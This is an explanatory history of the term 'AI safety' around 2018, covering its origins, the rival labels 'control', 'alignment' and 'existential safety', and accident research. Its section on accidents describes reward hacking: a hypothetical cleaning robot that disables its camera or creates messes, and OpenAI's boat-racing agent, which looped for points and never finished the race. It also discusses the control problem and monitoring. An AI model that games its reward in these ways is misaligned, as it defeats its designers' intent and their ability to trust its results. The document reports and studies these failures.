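# "AI safety" in public debate around 2018: what the term meant, who used it and what it did to policy

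## The AI debate in the years around 2018

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence from doing harm. Between about 2014 and 2019, the phrase spread from a small research community to newspapers, company principles and government reports, where people used it to refer to different harms. Some meant malfunctioning robots or driverless cars, while others meant human extinction caused by machines far more intelligent than people. People at the time usually treated biased decisions and job losses as separate concerns.

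### The basic terms

Most of the AI that made news in those years relied on machine learning. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, explains the method with the example of a company that wants to stop fraudulent log-ins. In an older approach, programmers would have interviewed security experts and turned their rules into code. With machine learning, the company instead collects past log-in attempts, labels each one in hindsight as fraudulent or genuine, and has a program search for a rule that fits the labels. The search starts from a model, a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers called parameters, which the Council compares to knobs on a box. Training adjusts the parameters until the model scores well on an objective function, a formula that rewards a close match with the examples and usually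 simplicity too. The company holds back part of its data to test whether the finished model works on cases not used in training.

Two weaknesses of such models mattered for the debate. Anyone with access to a model can inspect all of its millions of parameters, but cannot read from them why it gave a particular answer. Models can also fail in unexpected ways. For example, researchers had made pictures that look like random noise to a person but that image-labelling models identify with high confidence as a particular object.

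Narrow AI is a system that performs one kind of task. Fraud detectors, translation programs and shopping recommendations of the period were all examples. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, so that one program could translate a contract, plan a journey and learn bookkeeping. Nobody had built one by 2018. The Council saw a "broad chasm" between the two and thought AGI was at least decades away, while noting that expert guesses ranged from 2030 to centuries ahead. The gap has since narrowed. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), a history of research on extinction risk from AI, describes recent language models as the first to come close to being general-purpose systems.

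Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds people in nearly every cognitive task. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated it with a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which could best reach that goal by turning the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. A badly chosen goal and enough ability to pursue it make the machine dangerous, even without malice. One proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is the "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. In this scenario, a machine good enough at designing machines builds a better one, which then builds an even better one. The Council thought it far from certain that anything like this could happen.

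The last basic term is existential risk, which Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applied to any threat of premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of permanent and drastic damage to its prospects. A stable world regime that permanently blocked technical progress would therefore count, even if nobody died. A nuclear war that killed nearly everyone would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Bostrom listed AI as one possible source of such risks, alongside biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology.

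### From an image contest to a year of scandals

The events behind the debate began with the ImageNet challenge, an image recognition competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. Research teams submitted programs that sorted photographs into a thousand categories. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), reports that the best entry had an error rate of 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 16.4 per cent in 2012. Most of that fall came in 2012, as the best result in 2011 was still about 26 per cent.

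The winning program of 2012 was a deep neural network, a model built from many layers of simple units loosely inspired by brain cells. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network of this kind with 60 million parameters, trained on 1.3 million images using graphics processors to make the training fast enough. By 2015 the best entry had an error rate of 3.5 per cent, compared with roughly 5 per cent for a person on the same measure.

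Researchers took the 2012 result as a sign that deep learning, the use of such networks, would succeed on other problems too. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that the field also came to judge methods by how well they work when data and computing power are plentiful, the conditions in which deep learning does best. That shift favoured organisations rich in both, which helps explain why a few companies feature so heavily in this history. OpenAI, one of those companies, calculated that the computing power behind landmark systems had doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. A later estimate that Burden and colleagues reproduce shows slower growth after 2012, though still much faster than before, with a doubling every 5.7 months until about 2015 and every 9.9 months from then on.

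In July 2014, while these results were accumulating, Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014). The book compared humanity's position before a hypothetical superintelligent machine with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, and it drew press attention. Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because deep learning was drawing people and money into AI at the same time.

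AlphaGo drew wide public attention in March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles at the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought, had trained the program. Lee resigned the last game on 15 March after 280 moves (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Tens of millions of people in China followed the live streams. In a post on Google's blog that week, DeepMind estimated that a human player would have had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing AlphaGo's most admired move. AlphaGo was narrow AI, and DeepMind wrote in the same post that the company was still a long way from a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks.

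Governments then turned to national AI strategies. Canada announced one in March 2017, and China's State Council issued its own on 20 July of that year, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The Chinese plan aimed to make the country the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, a goal that Triolo and Goodrich called attention-grabbing in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). DataGovHub's *G20 AI Strategies* (2019) lists 2018 strategies for France, Germany and India.

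*Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018) counted 18 such strategies by November 2018, half of them funded. Funding ranged from under 25 million US dollars in Australia to nearly two billion in South Korea. The United States funded a great deal of AI research but had no coordinated strategy. Industry was the top priority in eight of the documents and scientific research in seven. Dutton sorted their contents into eight policy areas, which included ethical standards, skills and inclusion, but not safety. This suggests that an informed observer in 2018 could survey national AI policy without needing safety as a category. It does not prove that governments ignored the subject, because the categories were Dutton's and not their own.

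The year 2018 also brought a run of scandals. In March, reporters revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of more than 50 million Facebook users, a figure later raised to as many as 87 million (DW, *Facebook data scandal*, 2018). The AI Now Institute's *Ethics, Organizing, and Accountability*, a talk from October 2018, lists much of the rest. Also in March, there were deaths involving self-driving cars, and news broke that Google was building AI for Project Maven, a US Department of Defense drone surveillance programme. In July, the American Civil Liberties Union showed that Amazon's facial recognition service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with criminals. In October, news broke that a résumé-scanning system at Amazon had marked applicants down for having the word "women" in their résumés.

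Some of this was not strictly about AI, and some of it was not new. The Cambridge Analytica affair was mainly about who could access personal data. A year-end article in the Press Herald (2018), a Maine newspaper, noted that in many cases the public had simply become aware of problems years in the making.

### Who took part

Four institutes argued that advanced AI could end human history. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the oldest in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build a benevolent superintelligent machine. It later turned to the dangers of such machines, and around the beginning of 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wanted time and talent for the mathematical problem of controlling a system smarter than its makers. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, wanted scholars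 to treat threats to humanity's whole future as a serious field of study. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, launched at Cambridge in 2013, wanted policymakers to take these threats just as seriously. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, wanted AI researchers to take up the cause and sought their support through conferences and an open letter.

The companies had other aims. DeepMind's founders wanted to build general-purpose AI and then apply it to problems such as climate change and disease. OpenAI, which started in 2015 with the support of Elon Musk and the investor Sam Altman, wanted to develop AGI and spread its benefits widely. Google wanted to put machine learning into every product, as its chief executive Sundar Pichai said in 2016, while keeping the trust of the public and its own staff. The companies and the institutes were not clearly separate, however. The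 *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, records that in 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy counted grants of 30 million dollars to OpenAI and 3.75 million to MIRI as part of the same AI safety funding programme.

Researchers on fairness and accountability studied systems already in use. The most prominent group among them in 2018 was the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker had launched at New York University in November 2017. It wanted to establish who is responsible for the harm when an automated system denies someone a benefit or a job, and it wanted regulators, courts and organised workers to have the power to hold those responsible to account. Crawford and Whittaker criticised companies that offered statistical "bias busting" tools for what the two women regarded as social problems. They thought voluntary ethics codes were a good start but lacked accountability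 to the public.

Labour economists wanted governments to prepare for changes in the demand for labour. The White House Council of Economic Advisers expected automation to hit lower-wage jobs hardest and widen the pay gap between more and less educated workers. It called for retraining and for the gains to be shared broadly. Few governments made this a priority. In Dutton's comparison of national strategies, skills and the future of work ranked seventh of eight areas, ahead of inclusion.

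Legislators wanted explanations, above all from Facebook after March 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, appeared before the US Senate in April and the European Parliament in May. Europe's new data protection law took effect that May, but Crawford and Whittaker complained that calls to regulate facial recognition in the United States had led to no action in Washington. Journalists wanted stories that general readers could follow, and by choosing whom to quote, they strongly influenced which of these groups the public heard. The Press Herald's article on the scandals, for instance, drew on AI Now's list and quoted Whittaker on an "accountability crisis" in technology.

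Nearly everyone in this debate could claim to favour AI safety, but they used the term differently. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council had applied it mainly to physical equipment, where the challenge was to build machines that worked in the laboratory and also behaved safely in unexpected conditions outside it. The council discussed decisions about people as a matter of fairness, though it acknowledged that the two problems are technically related. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were concerned with the survival of humanity. The AI Now Institute's *Let's begin with better regulation* (2018) uses the term in a third way, arguing against a "national AI safety body", meaning a single regulator for all AI. AI Now preferred to strengthen the agencies that already oversee each sector. Its models were the US regulators of aviation and road traffic, both of which exist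 to keep people safe.

In 2018, a company's "AI safety" team might have been testing the brakes of a driverless car or working out how to control a machine that nobody yet knew how to build, and a senator could not have told which from the term alone. The questions are how people came to use one phrase for such different things, and which of those meanings governments took up.

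## Where the phrase "AI safety" came from and which names it replaced

Researchers worried about harmful machines for decades before "AI safety" became the usual name for the subject. Some of the earlier names implied that it was a problem of moral philosophy, and others that it was a problem of engineering.

### From machine ethics to AI safety engineering

The *Timeline of AI safety* traces the name "machine ethics" to a 1987 article by the journalist Mitchell Waldrop in *AI Magazine*. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it, so programmers should choose them deliberately. The model was Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which the robots in his stories must obey. On this view, the hard part is deciding what a machine ought to do. A 2005 symposium shaped the field, and a 2008 book, *Moral Machines*, described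 how one might build "artificial moral agents".

In 1995 M. Rodd published "Safe AI—is this possible?" in an engineering journal. The title treats safety as a property that a machine, like any other equipment, may or may not have, and it doesn't require the machine to have morals.

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for the benevolent machine the Singularity Institute had set out to build. As Burden and colleagues explain, the machine's main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would use experience to correct its idea of friendliness. Yudkowsky later proposed that such a system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. The name focused attention on the machine's motives. Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to have potentially near-absolute physical power, so the outcome would depend on how it chose to use that power.

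According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering" in 2010, with "AI Safety" as the short form, and first presented the idea at a peer-reviewed conference in 2011. The co-author is evidently a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker, so the claim rests on Yampolskiy's own account.

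Yampolskiy modelled AI safety on computer security, where engineers try to reduce the number of successful attacks because a company can usually recover from one. He thought failures of today's narrow AI were about as serious as those attacks. A superintelligent system might allow no recovery from a single failure, so the aim there had to be zero failures. Yampolskiy, who originated the phrase, already used it for everything from offensive software to extinction. The 2016 paper also lists past failures of AI, including a fatal crash of a self-driving car, photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and a program for predicting reoffending that "acted racist".

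Yampolskiy claims only that, to the best of his knowledge, he was the first to use "AI safety" in a peer-reviewed publication, and he allows that someone may have used it informally before 2010. The closest known forerunner is Rodd's title, which Yampolskiy cites, and no earlier use of the exact phrase has been found. This is only weak evidence that he coined it, since an informal use would most likely be in an old mailing list or an unrecorded talk. The words are also ordinary, and anyone who asked in 1995 whether safe AI was possible could easily have said "AI safety".

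He also claims to have made the phrase popular, but the evidence for this is weaker. The phrase had reached Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed MIRI, by July 2013, when it published a piece titled "Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering". The 2016 paper cites eleven web pages to show that leading researchers had accepted the term, but those with a date in their address all come from August 2014 or later, by which time four years had passed. The phrase reached a larger public through events that began at a conference in January 2015, and Yampolskiy is not on its programme.

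Two rival names came into wider use in 2014. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used "the control problem" for the problem of how to cope with a machine whose preferences may differ from those of its operator. Locking the machine inside a secure computer would count as a partial solution. In November of that year, Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, described a "value alignment problem", in which the task is to prevent that difference in preferences from arising. He wanted this problem to be an intrinsic part of the field's mainstream agenda. Shapiro and Shachter had already used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, but few people ever cited it.

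By late 2016 the names overlapped. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at Berkeley, ranked three of them from broad to narrow in *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (2016). He used "safety" for the whole range of risks from AI and "control" for the work of keeping systems from pursuing the wrong thing. "Value alignment" was narrower still and meant working out how to build systems that share human preferences.

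### Puerto Rico, the letter and the grants

The Future of Life Institute held the conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with support from the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. About 80 people came. The organising committee included Stuart Russell, Google's director of research and three founders of DeepMind, which made it hard to dismiss the event as a gathering of outsiders. The organisers excluded journalists and did not allow anyone to repeat a participant's remarks without permission.

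The Puerto Rico conference's official title, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", did not mention safety. The Future of Life Institute called it an "AI safety conference" on a web page from October, nine months later (*AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). The programme on that page was much broader than the institute's interest in extinction. On the Saturday, economists discussed how to limit harm to workers. On the Sunday, Bostrom, Musk and others spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Yudkowsky on the panel. The Monday session dealt with law, including who should be liable when a driverless car kills someone.

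The open letter that came out of the meeting didn't put the phrase in its title either. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and a longer document of research priorities accompanied it. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the institute, wrote the first drafts, and more than five thousand people eventually signed. Conn (2015), in the Future of Life Institute's review *2015*, reports that essentially everyone at the conference had signed by its end. The wording was broad enough that a computer scientist who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still sign out of a wish for robust software.

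Musk supplied the other label, "AI safety", when the institute announced on 15 January that he would give it 10 million dollars for a worldwide research programme. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, which Robohub reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). So "robust and beneficial" had become "AI safety" within about two weeks of the conference. Most of the money was to go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015). The institute received nearly 300 applications and on 1 July named 37 winning teams, which shared 7 million dollars from Musk and Open Philanthropy, an average of about 190,000 dollars. Conn calls them "AI safety research teams". The programme probably did more to spread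 the phrase than any paper, since the applicants now had a financial reason to think of their work as AI safety.

The Christian Science Monitor described the same grant very differently to readers outside the field. Its article *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* said the money would go to an organisation concerned with "existential risks facing humanity".

Counts of the phrase in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, are of limited use because they mostly track the growth of writing about AI. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists 29,800 results for "artificial intelligence safety" in 2014 and 52,700 in 2019. But it also lists 683 for 1980, thirty years before Yampolskiy coined the phrase, and 463 that year for "friendly artificial intelligence", two decades before Yudkowsky's institute existed. The search must have picked up papers that merely contain those words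 somewhere. Between 2014 and 2019 the "safety" figure grew by 77 per cent and the "friendly" figure by 74 per cent, even though researchers were abandoning "Friendly AI" in those years.

Nerlich (2024), in *AI safety*, searched the news database Nexis for the phrase and found that English-language coverage rose sharply only after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Nerlich dates the start of the wave to 2015, but bases this on events such as the open letter and the founding of OpenAI. If that is right, "AI safety" was in use by 2018 but still uncommon in newspapers by later standards. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* has careful counts of research papers, including 11,829 from the United States between 2019 and 2024. These counts start too late to show how common the phrase was in 2018, and they cover papers on the topic whether or not the phrase appears in them.

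### A respectable name or a single problem

David Krueger, an AI researcher who had argued about extinction risk with colleagues since the early years of deep learning, thinks people worried about that risk adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their work legitimate. In Krueger's account, they widened the subject to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The effort partly succeeded, but Krueger's *Diary of a Doomer* describes what reached mainstream AI research in those years as a "sanitized" version that left out the extinction risk.

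Andrew Critch, a mathematician working on AI at Berkeley, called "AI safety" a "euphemism for preventing human extinction risk" in a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Critch dated the habit to around 2015 and 2016, but wasn't sure it had been a mistake, because computer scientists before 2018 found it hard to discuss bad outcomes of any kind. Researchers promised benefits to society in grant applications and left out the harms. Critch's rough guess was that at least 30 per cent of AI researchers in 2020 would concede that extinction was a real possibility, a figure that would have rounded to zero six years earlier.

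Krueger's and Critch's accounts are not independent, however. In 2020 they co-wrote a research agenda that argued for a new name, and people who want to replace a term have some incentive to describe the old one as a disguise. Both were also recalling choices made years earlier.

The other explanation is that the researchers meant what they said. They saw one technical problem that begins with clumsy robots and gets worse as machines become more capable, and "AI safety" was the natural name for all of it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016), a research agenda from MIRI, is good evidence for this. MIRI had never hidden its fear of extinction, so it had little need for a term that disguised it. Yet the agenda starts from the machine learning of the day and requires that any solution also work for systems far more capable than those in existence. It rules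 out methods that work only because the system hasn't discovered some fact or thought of some strategy.

Critch also believes in this continuity, up to a point. Keeping a car on the road and keeping humanity in existence are mathematically alike because both require steering a changing system away from unacceptable states, so some solutions for today's systems should carry over. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post responding to the interview, explains why not all of them will. Even if engineers made every autonomous vehicle safe, humanity could still die out from the combined side effects of many interacting AI systems. Yampolskiy had noticed a different limit to the continuity. Software companies find bugs by releasing unfinished products to willing users, and nobody should try that with a superintelligence.

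Letters and drafts from 2014 and 2015 would be the best evidence for choosing between the two accounts. If the people who promoted the phrase considered "existential risk" and rejected it for fear of putting off computer scientists, Krueger is right about their motive. The other account can be tested against the research. Teams that believed in a single problem should have asked whether each method would still work after a large jump in capability, and lost interest in methods that wouldn't, while teams that only wanted cover had no reason to do so.

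*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known paper of the period, deals with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Critch points out that someone who finds extinction risk ridiculous can read the whole paper without being put off. We would expect this if the paper was written tactfully, but also if it was about a problem that exists at every scale, so it doesn't help much here.

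*Scalable AI control*, a text from the period on the website Arbital, gives both reasons. In it, Christiano recommends working on methods that will keep functioning as AI systems become more capable, which is the continuity view. Christiano adds that this concept is "probably more broadly acceptable" than alternatives such as "the superintelligence control problem". The passage concerns "control" and not "safety", but it shows that a researcher could sincerely hold the technical belief and still choose words with the audience in mind. Both accounts are probably true of many of the same people. Tact explains their choice of word better than the belief in a single problem does, though that belief better explains their research.

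Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, offer a third explanation, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They begin with safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. As AI became more complex and spread into more of life, they argue, the word came to cover new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and extinction. This reverses Krueger's order of events, in which extinction came first and car crashes were added later. Fearnley and Habli trace the word "safety", which engineers had long used, while Krueger traces a group of people who adopted it. Krueger's version fits the years around 2015 better, because the people who spread the phrase "AI safety" were already thinking about extinction before they began using it. Technical change may well explain more of the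 phrase's later history.

### Why "alignment" came next, and then "existential safety"

"AI safety" was too broad a name for specialists who wanted to say what they worked on. Yudkowsky remarked in November 2017 that "Friendly AI" was going out of style in favour of "AI alignment", which "smacks less of anthropomorphism". Christiano had used "AI control" for years, but some colleagues disliked it, and in 2017 Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested "alignment" in its place.

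Christiano agreed, and in April 2018 he published a definition under which an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Alignment therefore depends on what the system is trying to do, even if it makes mistakes. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges, is aligned but misinformed. An AI that knows what its operator wants and pursues something else is misaligned, and greater ability makes it more dangerous. The definition separated the problem that mattered most to researchers worried about extinction from problems such as car crashes, which they could leave to others.

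New publications then established the term "alignment". The Alignment Newsletter started in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, followed in July. The Future of Life Institute launched an AI Alignment Podcast the same year. Newcomers to the field now saw the word in the titles of what they read. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI safety" had been the most common term until recently and that "AI alignment" was now more popular.

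Some in the field also complained that "safety" set the wrong target. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that engineers can already build AI that won't destroy the world, and that the hard part is building AI that is both safe and capable enough to matter.

"Alignment" didn't stay precise for long. Wei Dai, a regular participant in these discussions, objected to Christiano's definition because it left out problems Dai thought just as urgent, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AI systems. Dai also believed MIRI had used the word earlier, in a wider sense. Christiano disputed the history but agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle which research should take priority. Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* says that people also used "alignment" for the community itself, and for any technical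 work meant to keep AI from destroying humanity.

The euphemistic use of "AI safety" had begun to displace the ordinary meaning. Critch reports in the 2020 interview that many people had said some version of "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety", which makes no sense if the words are taken literally. Critch did not think "alignment" solved the problem, because it describes one machine serving one person. Critch thought extinction was more likely to come from many AI systems with many owners, much as each driver gains from driving but the resulting pollution harms everyone. This could happen even if each machine were individually aligned.

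The agenda that Critch and Krueger published in May 2020 used the term "existential safety". In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Critch recalled promoting the short form "AI x-safety" for about five years as a replacement for "(long-term) AI safety". Critch wanted the term to cover only human extinction, not the other permanent losses in Bostrom's definition of existential risk, because people can agree far more easily on what extinction is than on which other futures are as bad. In 2023, Burden and colleagues used "existential safety" more broadly, for any risk from AI that is morally comparable to extinction.

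## Safety as the prevention of accidents

In engineering, safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. The *IEC61508 Guide*, an introduction to an international standard for electronic control systems, focuses its definition on people and includes damage to property or the environment because such damage can indirectly injure people.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on the vocabulary of the field, follows Abraham de Moivre, who in 1711 defined risk as the expected value of harm. Suppose a warehouse robot has two faults. One makes it drop a parcel about ten times a year, costing 200 dollars each time, so the expected harm is 2,000 dollars a year. The other has a one in 1,000 chance each year of starting a fire that would cost 5 million dollars, so the expected harm is 5,000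 dollars a year. The fire is the larger risk, although it will probably never happen. Engineers can reduce it by making a fire less likely or by limiting the damage, such as by installing sprinklers. If they cut the chance to one in 10,000, the risk falls to 500 dollars a year.

People have to decide whether 500 dollars a year is acceptable, because the calculation can't show that. The warehouse's owner and staff may disagree.

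### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain (Google's deep learning team), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is about a narrower class of harms, called accidents. An accident happens when a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results because of how it was designed or trained. A failure caused by a worn brake pad would not count. Amodei and colleagues noted that people in public discussions often called the prevention of such accidents "AI safety". They also supported work on privacy, fairness and security, but listed these as related problems.

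Many of the examples Amodei and colleagues gave involve reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Over time it learns to act in ways that get more reward. To show what can go wrong, they imagined a robot that cleans offices.

The robot might cause *negative side effects*. If it earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it has no reason to steer around a vase in its way. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls, sockets and furniture, and nobody can list everything worth protecting. A penalty for any change to the room would avoid the need for a list, but it would give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. "Doing nothing" is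 also tricky to define, because a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

*Reward hacking* means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded when it sees no mess can turn off its camera. A robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make new messes to clean. If a designer notices that thorough cleaning takes a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using it, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

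*Scalable oversight* is difficult because good feedback takes a lot of time to give. The best test of the robot's work might be whether the user would be happy after inspecting the office for several hours, but nobody can do that after every action. The robot has to learn mostly from signals that are easy to check, such as visible dirt, which would miss a mess hidden under the rug. It also has to treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, though it can only occasionally ask whether anyone has lost something. Amodei and colleagues suggested showing the agent its true reward in a small share of cases, so that it could learn which of the easily checked signals to trust.

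*Safe exploration* is a problem because an agent learns by trying things, some of which may be dangerous. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Programmers can forbid the dangers they foresee, for example by giving a robot helicopter a fixed rule for pulling up near the ground. A system that runs a power grid could probably cause too many kinds of disaster for programmers to list. Practising in simulation helps, as long as the simulation resembles the real world.

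Finally, the robot needs *robustness to distributional shift*, the ability to cope with conditions unlike those it was trained in. Harsh chemicals that worked on a factory floor could do a lot of damage in an office, and a robot that has never met a pet might try to wash one with soap. Machine learning systems often make such mistakes with high confidence, so nobody gets a warning. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that usually perform well in new conditions and can detect when they are performing badly.

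### The boat race

In December 2016, six months after the paper, OpenAI published a real example of reward hacking. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other players, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

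The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race. Yet its score, the measure its designers had chosen, was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

The boat harmed nobody, so this was an accident only by analogy, but it showed that the problem occurred in ordinary systems of 2016. Nothing in the training had gone wrong, and a more capable learner would have raced no better under the same reward. OpenAI suggested having agents imitate human players or learn from people's judgements of their behaviour, but warned that these methods might have faults of their own.

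### A meaning that needed no forecast

Public discussion of accidents had concentrated on superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out such scenarios, which they considered unnecessary and a source of imprecise speculation. They based their case for more research on observable trends: the growing use of reinforcement learning, more complicated environments, and systems that act directly on the world instead of giving advice. They expected their work to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

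The accident sense also suited companies, because it turned safety into a list of technical problems that their own staff could work on, and solving them would make products work better. Amodei and colleagues also mentioned a commercial danger, that even small accidents could cause a "justified loss of trust in automated systems". Officials could use the same sense without taking a position on AGI. A White House workshop in June 2016, described in Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), used the example of a driverless car in a construction zone on a rainy night.

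DeepMind researchers sorted these problems into categories that don't depend on how intelligent a system is. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning agents and divided the problems into two kinds. In specification problems, the reward differs from what the designers want, as in the boat race. In robustness problems, the reward is right, but the agent may still behave badly, for example when conditions change. In September 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers added a third category, assurance, which covers ways to monitor and control a system while it runs.

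Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and DeepMind with Google founded the Partnership on AI in late 2016 to agree on good practice. Partnership on AI's *About Us* page lists "Safety-Critical AI" first among its themes, with healthcare and transport as its main areas. Fairness and labour are separate themes. Safety-Critical AI was already on the list in May 2017, when the research institute Data & Society (2017) announced that it was joining. The working group's charter, Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI* (2021), is broader, covering urgent safety questions in medicine and transport as well as longer-term ones about more capable systems. It also raises the question of who defines what counts as safe, which the engineering definition leaves open by using the word "unacceptable".

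The third of the seven AI principles Google published in June 2018 was "Be built and tested for safety". The company promised to avoid "unintended results that create risks of harm", which is close to the definition of an accident in the 2016 paper. It also promised to follow best practices in AI safety research, to test some systems in constrained environments and to monitor them after release. Separate principles covered unfair bias and privacy. The safety principle set no threshold for acceptable risk and required systems only to be "appropriately cautious", so an outsider would have struggled to show that Google had broken it.

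### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

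| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | a vehicle | expected no conflict |
| 5.2 | an unknown object | treated the object as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | a vehicle and an unknown object by turns | expected it to stay still or drive along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | a bicycle | expected it to stay still, then to ride along the next lane |
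| 1.5 | an unknown object | planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | a bicycle | recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | a bicycle | sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |

The system detected Herzberg in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking steadily across the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a marked crossing only if it kept classifying them as one.

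Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the system time to check the danger and the human operator time to take over, but the system gave no alert when the pause began. If the hardest braking it was allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

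The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was about 243 feet away, and it would have needed roughly 200 feet to stop, even with the system's braking limits and the one-second pause. It could therefore have stopped in time if it had predicted her path correctly at that point.

The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Connecticut Public (2018) reported that the operator had told investigators soon after the crash that neither phone in the car was in use until the call to the emergency services. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment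 of risks, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also named as factors Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber had removed several layers of protection. It had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking during tests and cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera pointed at the operator, but managers rarely reviewed how operators behaved.

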